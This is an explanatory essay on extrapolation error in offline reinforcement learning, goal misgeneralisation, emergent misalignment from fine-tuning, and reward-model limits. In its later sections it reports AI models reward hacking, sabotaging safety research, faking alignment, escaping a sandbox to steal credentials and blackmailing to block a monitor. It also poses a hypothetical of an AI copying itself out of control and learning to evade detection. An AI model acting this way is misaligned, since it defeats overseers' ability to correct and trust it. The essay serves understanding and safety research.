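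The update then copies the error backwards, as it did from the fork to the lobby. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward on the bridge, the bridge's value settles at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 instead of 4.5. The depot, one step earlier, gets 6.48 instead of 4.05.

Shared features can make the error grow. Suppose exit B's estimate rises by 1.2 whenever the bridge's value rises by 1, because the network treats the two as similar. The next update raises the bridge's value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, the one after by about 1.17, and so on without limit. If B's estimate rose by only 0.5 for each rise of 1 in the bridge's value, the increases would shrink and the values would settle. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) prove in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* that ordinary neural-network training can diverge through such a loop.

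### Learning from another agent's experience

Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They trained it on three kinds of record, each covering a million steps:

| Record | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|
| Final buffer | One agent learned the task while adding a lot of random noise to its actions. A second agent then learned from everything the first had done. |
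| Concurrent | Two agents learned at the same time from the same growing record, but only one of them controlled the robot. |
| Imitation | A trained expert controlled the robot, and a new agent learned from its actions. |

In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. The concurrent test is the most striking because both agents used the same algorithm and received the same data, yet the gap was large in every trial. Only the acting agent's values stayed stable.

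Good demonstrations didn't help either. The learner trained on the expert's record soon began choosing actions the expert had never taken, and its value estimates rose rapidly out of control. An expert's record contains few examples of what happens after a wrong action. By contrast, DDPG learned two much simpler tasks from only 5,000 steps of random actions, which covered most of what could happen in those tasks.

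Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent test on 57 Atari games, and the passive learner again generally did worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average.

Their results also suggest that overestimates explain only part of the problem. The passive agent strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the 57 games. In further tests on four games, the researchers had the passive agent learn from the acting agent's estimates, so that it no longer copied its own mistakes. This removed the excess overestimation but closed only a small part of the performance gap. Copying therefore makes the problem worse, but the underlying cause is poor generalisation to actions that the data barely cover. Even without large overestimates,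 a learner can choose badly if it ranks those actions in the wrong order.

Even when the passive agent started as a copy of a well-trained agent, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games once it trained only on what the original did. More updates on the same data also made passive agents worse. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 percent of the training data came from the passive agent's own actions, and it disappeared when half did.

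### Why the lasting errors differ

An online learner, which can act while it learns, would take exit B because of its high estimate. With a step size of 0.5, the first trip lowers the estimate from 8 to 6.5 and the second lowers it to 5.75. Exit C now has the highest estimate, at 6, so the learner tries that exit and corrects its estimate too. Exits D and E never have the highest estimate, so their estimates stay too low, as in the hot stove effect.

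| | True value | First estimate | After online learning | After offline learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exit B | 5 | 8 | About 5 | 8 |
| Exit C | 5 | 6 | About 5 | 6 |
| Exit D | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Exit E | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bridge | 4.5 | – | About 4.5 | 7.2 |

The offline learner keeps its high estimates as well as its low ones. It chooses the action with the highest estimate and uses that estimate as the value of the bridge, so overestimates distort both. Like the online learner, it can also miss a good option that it undervalues.

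An online learner can also extrapolate badly for a while. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) found sudden jumps in the value estimates of a simulated walking robot learning online, along with dips in its performance. They limited the values used in each update to the range already estimated for recorded actions, which kept learning stable until new experience corrected the mistakes.

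### Remedies

#### Staying close to recorded actions

To fix this, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed considering only actions like those in the record. Their program, BCQ, trains a separate network to imitate the recorded actions. In each state, this network generates ten candidates, another network adjusts them slightly, and BCQ takes the one with the highest value. At the roundabout, every candidate would be exit A, so the bridge would get its correct value of 4.5.

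BCQ matched or beat the agent that gathered the data in every test, although simple imitation did better when the data came from an expert. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that a version that stores its values in a table finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, provided that actions have predictable results and the record doesn't break off partway through an episode. But if exit B really led to a reward of 9, BCQ would still take A. When the researchers allowed larger adjustments to an expert's actions, performance fell.

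Deciding which actions count as close requires a further assumption. In *Frictional Q-Learning*, Kim and Lee (2026) assume that the recorded actions in each state lie near a smooth surface with few dimensions. Their algorithm favours small changes along this surface over changes that leave it. It performed competitively on standard simulated-robot tasks, which suggests that the assumption is reasonable there. However, an action's distance from the surface doesn't establish whether the action is good or bad.

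Gulcehre and colleagues avoid taking a maximum during training. Their program learns the value of continuing as the recorded agent did, and picks the highest-valued action only after training. This would keep the error at exit B from spreading to the bridge, but the program would still take exit B once it started picking actions. They therefore also train it to rank recorded actions above unrecorded ones, especially in successful episodes.

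#### Lowering unfamiliar estimates

Another approach is to lower the learner's values for actions that are not in the record. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the usual update that lowers the values of actions the current policy would choose relative to the values of recorded ones. If the penalty lowers the value of every untried exit by 4, B falls from 8 to 4 and the program chooses A. If it lowers them by only 2, B falls to 6 and the program still chooses B. The penalty has to be larger than B's lead over A to change the choice, and there is no way to tell from the record how much of that lead is an error.

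*RankQ* (2026) points out that this penalty has no limit, so long training can push values far too low. A variant called calibrated Q-learning restrains the penalty to avoid suppressing actions that may be good. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) reports that stronger fixed pessimism eventually harms performance. Its adaptive version cut a standardised measure of overestimation by more than half, from 0.380 to 0.165, but raised the success rate only from 49 to 51.5 percent. This fits the finding by Ostrovski and colleagues that overestimation is only part of the problem.

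*Beyond Penalization* (2026) sorts unfamiliar actions into beneficial and detrimental groups to avoid rejecting good actions along with bad ones. In one check, the learner gave higher values to the actions in the beneficial group. But those values are the learner's own estimates for unfamiliar actions, so they can't confirm that the sorting is right.

#### Measuring uncertainty

A learner could instead be cautious only where its estimates are unreliable. One way to measure reliability is to train several networks and see how much their estimates differ. If four networks value exit B at 11, 9, 7 and 5, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves about 3.5, so the learner chooses exit A. But similar networks trained on the same record can make the same mistake. If all four valued exit B at 8, the standard deviation would be zero and the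 estimate would stay at 8.

Fujimoto and colleagues tried groups of four and ten networks on the expert's record and trained a policy to choose the actions on which the networks disagreed least. The values became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ. More recently, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses actions with lower uncertainty to calculate updates, so that fewer unreliable estimates spread to other states. This method also depends on accurate uncertainty estimates for actions missing from the record.

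### What pessimism assumes

Pessimism isn't always the best choice, even though it sounds safe. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) study a learner that must pick one option from a fixed record of rewards. The learner scores each option by its average reward plus α/√n, where n is the number of times the option appears. A negative α makes the learner pessimistic about rarely tried options, and a positive α makes it optimistic.

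Suppose option A averages 0.5 over 100 trials and option B averages 0.6 over four.

| α | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (pessimistic) | 0.4 | 0.1 | A |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| 1 (optimistic) | 0.6 | 1.1 | B |

Xiao and colleagues prove that all three approaches are about equally good in the worst case, as long as α is not too large in either direction. A pessimistic method tends to find a good option if the record covers it well. When the record covers only the bad options well, a pessimistic method picks one of them, while an optimistic one picks something better.

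They also give a reason to favour pessimism. Suppose there are 100 options, and a random selection of them appears very often in the record while the others appear once each. The pessimistic learner then has a better performance guarantee than the optimistic one in at least 99 percent of cases. People also usually record sensible behaviour, such as doctors trying to cure their patients, which makes the record more likely to cover something good. But the learner can't tell from the rewards whether the people who made the record behaved sensibly.

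*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that offline learners often found good, safe policies on standard datasets even when the researchers replaced every reward with zero or reversed its sign. The learners were pessimistic about actions the data didn't cover, so they stayed close to the recorded behavior, which was mostly reasonable. Good performance on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right values.

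In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) compared ten algorithms on nine datasets and found no remedy that worked consistently well. They also found that researchers often tune supposedly offline methods by running them many times on the real task, without reporting how many. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an advertising bidding system whose developers could not tell from the logs which version of their program was best, so they used a simulator to compare versions with different penalties. In both cases, the trials supplied evidence that was missing from the recorded data.

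### Going online after offline training

If the learner can later act, it can gather evidence about untried actions itself, but its performance may get worse first. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) explains that pessimistic training lowers values only in states that the record contains. If a delivery program tries exit B and reaches a street with no records, that street may have an arbitrarily high estimated value. The update passes this value back to exit B, and the program keeps taking B until further trips correct the mistake.

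Wang and colleagues trained policies offline for three simulated robots and then let a standard online algorithm improve them. For two of the robots, performance fell almost to the level of random actions before it recovered. More cautious algorithms mostly avoided the drop but learned slowly. Using several networks to keep the values of new states low could also prevent the drop, but often prevented learning too. They had more success with a program that started from the offline policy and explored more only as its measured performance allowed.

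Offline training can also leave values too low. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that poor results in a record can lower the values of many earlier states and actions, and that these values stay too low after the learner goes online. The values became more accurate when the learner kept its offline policy but learned the values afresh from online experience.

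## How trained AI systems behave in situations their training did not cover

A program that learns from recorded experience can misjudge any action missing from the record. A program that gathers its own experience has a similar problem after training, when people use it in situations it has never encountered. The reward function might score the new situation correctly, but the program acts on a policy it learned from earlier ones.

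### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

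This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward function rewards. The reward function would have given 10 points for the coin anywhere, so it wasn't at fault. But a rule that gave 10 points for reaching the wall would have produced the same rewards on every training level, so that rule worked like a decoy in the bandit problems.

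Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and randomising more levels reduced it further. Suppose an agent that always runs right hits half of the randomly placed coins by accident. It then averages 9.9 points per level instead of 10. The loss is small, but 100,000 training levels would include 2,000 on which running right and fetching the coin can earn different rewards.

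The variety in training doesn't have to cover every case. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level could then find coins anywhere. Other tasks needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, the agents headed for that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They kept relying on location until the training mazes spread the cheese over quite a large region.

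Sometimes the training data don't determine which generalisation is right. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, and the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. Both choices are consistent with its training, so a designer who wanted the agent to seek lines would have had to include lines of other colours in the training data.

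The CoinRun agents had a critic that estimated values and an actor that chose actions, and the two generalised differently. The critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to other places, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. A learned value can therefore be wrong about a new situation, and the policy can also depart from it.

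*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE generalised correctly after further learning in the test levels without reward information. ACE could learn from these levels that the coin and the wall were separate things, but not which of them had earned the reward. It must have determined that from its earlier rewards and the assumptions built into its algorithm.

### Narrow training with broad effects

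A language model learns to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, and developers then usually train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Further training on a smaller set of examples, called fine-tuning, can change a model's behaviour in situations that seem unrelated to the examples.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones that its developers would not want, to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans.

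The misaligned answers made up 20 percent of its responses to a selected set of questions, compared with none from the original model. The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the selected set had only eight questions, and that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time.

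Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalised from the apparent intention behind the answers. A programmer who secretly sabotages a customer's code might well give malicious advice about other things, but a teacher who demonstrates a flaw probably wouldn't.

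The effect was stronger when the questions resembled the training examples, much like the generalisation gradients in people and animals. Asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the rate, even in some models that had seemed unaffected. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a case where the training data had even less visible connection to the resulting behaviour. A misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

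#### Rewarded cheating

These models learned by copying examples, so the experiments do not test the effects of reward. Anthropic tested those effects in a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which used reinforcement learning on the company's own coding tasks. The models could score highly by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. Those that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to share their trainers' goals.

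In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the main result with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, then put the trained models in new situations. In one, the model was a trading assistant that could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it.

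The table compares three ways of training a model that ended up cheating. The misalignment score is an average of ten measures, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that 30 percent of responses were harmful.

| Training | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Reward for cheating | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Reward for cheating, with a prompt saying that cheating is acceptable here | Close to that of models that never learned to cheat |
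| Documents presenting cheating as acceptable, then reward for cheating | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The prompt in the second row is called an inoculation prompt. It greatly reduced the effect on other behaviour, even though the model still cheated and the same programs earned a reward. As with the insecure code, the wider effect seems to depend on what the behaviour implied about the model. However, Jose and Stastny mention another group that found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested.

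In the third row, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents before the reinforcement learning. The documents described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests, and the model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when someone argued against it. Surprisingly, learning to cheat still made it broadly misaligned, so a model's stated opinion of cheating may be a poor guide to how rewarded cheating will change it. Jose and Stastny had more success when they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views, which the model adopted once it learned to cheat. They suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one.

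Rewarded cheating doesn't always spread this far. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports an exception, and in a larger experiment at Anthropic, the effect depended on the situation. Qi, Wright and colleagues, in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version before this training never made unauthorised attacks.

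The same model appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and no harmful way to raise its score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. Ordinary tests would therefore have missed the problem, much as a test of the CoinRun agents would have if the coin had stayed at the end of the level.

#### Why the effects spread

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers one explanation for why fine-tuning on harmful examples leads a model to give misaligned answers. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it identifies a pattern of internal activity that is associated with a persona and was present before fine-tuning. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as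 45.4 percent. On this account, the harmful examples strengthen a persona the model had already learned.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the starting model matters. The model's internal activity in response to a question before narrow fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. But the explanation for emergent misalignment is still contested, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The published percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models within an experiment than for comparing experiments.

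### Learned reward models

CoinRun's reward function can detect a coin anywhere, but nobody can write a similar rule for a helpful answer. Instead, developers often have people judge a sample of answers, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements and supply the reward signal. Because the reward model learns from that sample, its predictions can be wrong for answers unlike the ones people judged.

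Training makes this worse by searching for whatever the reward model scores highly. As with extrapolation error in recorded data, the highest score may belong to an unfamiliar answer that the network overrates. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains that developers therefore usually add a penalty for straying from the original distribution of behaviour. The language model is trained to maximise:

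average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the new policy and π₀ is the original one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the original model gives ordinary answers 99.9 percent of the time, and the reward model scores them at 5. The other 0.1 percent are strange answers that people would score at 0, but the reward model was not trained on anything like them and scores them at 9.

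| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of strange answers after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| No penalty | 100% |

A strong penalty keeps the strange answers rare. But the penalty depends on how unusual an answer is, not on whether it is bad, so the table would be the same if the strange answers really deserved a 9. To find out whether they do, people would have to judge some of them and add those judgements to the training data, which would serve the same purpose as the moved coins in CoinRun.

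Byrnes thinks this kind of penalty is unsuitable for the future AI he has in mind. He expects such an AI to invent and carry out strategies that nobody has tried, and a penalty that kept its behaviour familiar would prevent this.

### Corrections that come too late

An agent that runs past a coin loses 10 points, and further training can correct this behavior. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that for some actions the correction comes too late. A learner that plans ahead uses its learned values to judge a plan before acting. The reward function scores the result afterwards, so the update can only affect later choices.

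Suppose an AI values copying itself out of its developers' control at 4 and doing nothing at 0, while its reward function would score the escape at −100. The AI chooses the higher-valued action and escapes. With a step size of 0.5, the value of escaping then falls to −48, so the AI wouldn't choose it again. But the copy is already outside the developers' control, and if the AI made it before the update, the copy still values escaping at 4. If the AI had instead planned to rewrite its reward function, it might never have received the −100.

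Learners usually discover their overestimates by acting on them, so the hot stove effect leaves mainly underestimates. Learning this way is tolerable when a mistake means a few bad pastries, but an irreversible action may do all its damage on the first trial.

Developers could stage an escape in a simulation and penalise it there. This would help if the AI generalised from the simulation to real escapes, but it might learn a different lesson. Byrnes points out that developers can only penalise the lies they detect, so a penalty for lying looks the same to the learner as a penalty for getting caught lying. "Don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" both fit the training data, just as "fetch the coin" and "run right" did. Byrnes expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught.

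This argument shows that reward can't be relied on to prevent a first irreversible mistake, but not how likely an AI is to value highly a plan that would lead to one. That likelihood depends on how the AI's other training generalises.

An AI might also act to avoid a correction, as people do when they refuse a first cigarette. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports signs of the reasoning this would require. While reading transcripts for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally considered, unprompted, that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could protect its own in the same way. Højmark and Newman's best guess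 is that this habit grew out of reasoning about how to get rewards during training.

### What human writing covers

A language model's training text describes many situations in which the model has never acted. People have written about escaped AIs, contact with aliens and the end of the world, and have usually made clear what they thought of these events. A model could learn sensible responses to such events from this writing, without any reward from the events themselves, much as a warning can keep someone away from a high-voltage cable.

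In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes claims that an AI would apply ideas such as human flourishing badly in new cases. He considers the objection that language models already judge strange science-fiction scenarios quite well. He replies that these scenarios are not really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He says that truly new situations do arise, and gives the example of how new the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

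He concedes in his reply that reading can replace experience in a very wide range of cases. The reply also makes his claim hard to test, because a researcher can only describe a new case in familiar terms.

A reader commenting on the essay goes further, saying that Claude Opus already reasons in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. The reader would rather have a being with Claude's morality rule the world than a randomly selected person, and doubts that people handle truly new situations well. An ancient Egyptian, for example, might be appalled by modern morality, partly because hardly anyone now worships Ra.

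Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about part of this question wrongly. He considers today's language models basically fine, mainly because they imitate human writing. He is more worried about later systems, because he expects reinforcement learning to increasingly shape their behaviour and competition to favour AIs that are more aggressive and willing to bend rules. He expects that a new kind of AI will eventually be developed that doesn't learn by imitation at all.

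The fine-tuning experiments support part of this worry. GPT-4o had already been trained on human writing, but fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code still changed how it answered unrelated questions. Human writing also includes villains, and a model that can predict what a kind person would say can usually predict what a cruel one would say. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training favours simple solutions, which helps competence carry over to new situations but does less for good behaviour. It also argues that the main obstacle is not an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want.

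### Where the parallel with brains fails

Many language models have no separate estimate of value. Jose and Stastny, for example, trained theirs with a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. This process does not require the model to predict how much reward an answer will bring.

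The corridor argument still applies in a different form. If all four answers earn 0, none is better than average, so the rewards don't change the model. A fifth answer might have earned 1, but training can't reinforce an answer the model didn't write. However, a low probability doesn't necessarily reflect a low learned value. A dog that refuses to stay in the box has learned to expect something bad there, but a model may seldom give an answer simply because people seldom write it.

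A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, usually stay fixed while people use it. The model can respond to a correction during a conversation, but its weights don't change, and a new conversation normally starts without the correction. A person who keeps going past coins can learn from the disappointment, but a fixed model can repeat the same mistake with millions of users until its developers retrain it. Byrnes's argument about late corrections concerns an AI that keeps learning as it acts, whereas with a fixed model even a reversible mistake goes uncorrected until the next round of training. However, fixed weights also prevent bad experiences from eroding good behaviour.

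A language model picks up habits from text because its training makes it predict the next word, whether or not those habits would bring reward. Byrnes thinks people, by contrast, absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, and that this is why they mostly copy people they admire.

Those drives continue to act throughout a person's life. A rat's innate circuits can make salt attractive the first time the rat is short of it, but a language model usually has no active reward function after training. Byrnes illustrates what this might mean with a thought experiment in which a supernatural being offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. An AI whose training rewards depended only on visible behaviour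 would have received no such penalty for undetected harm.

Another reader objected that at least 1 to 5 percent of people might keep pressing the button, and that fear of punishment explains much of people's good behavior. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness only as evidence that a reward function can produce kindness, and makes no claim about how common it is.
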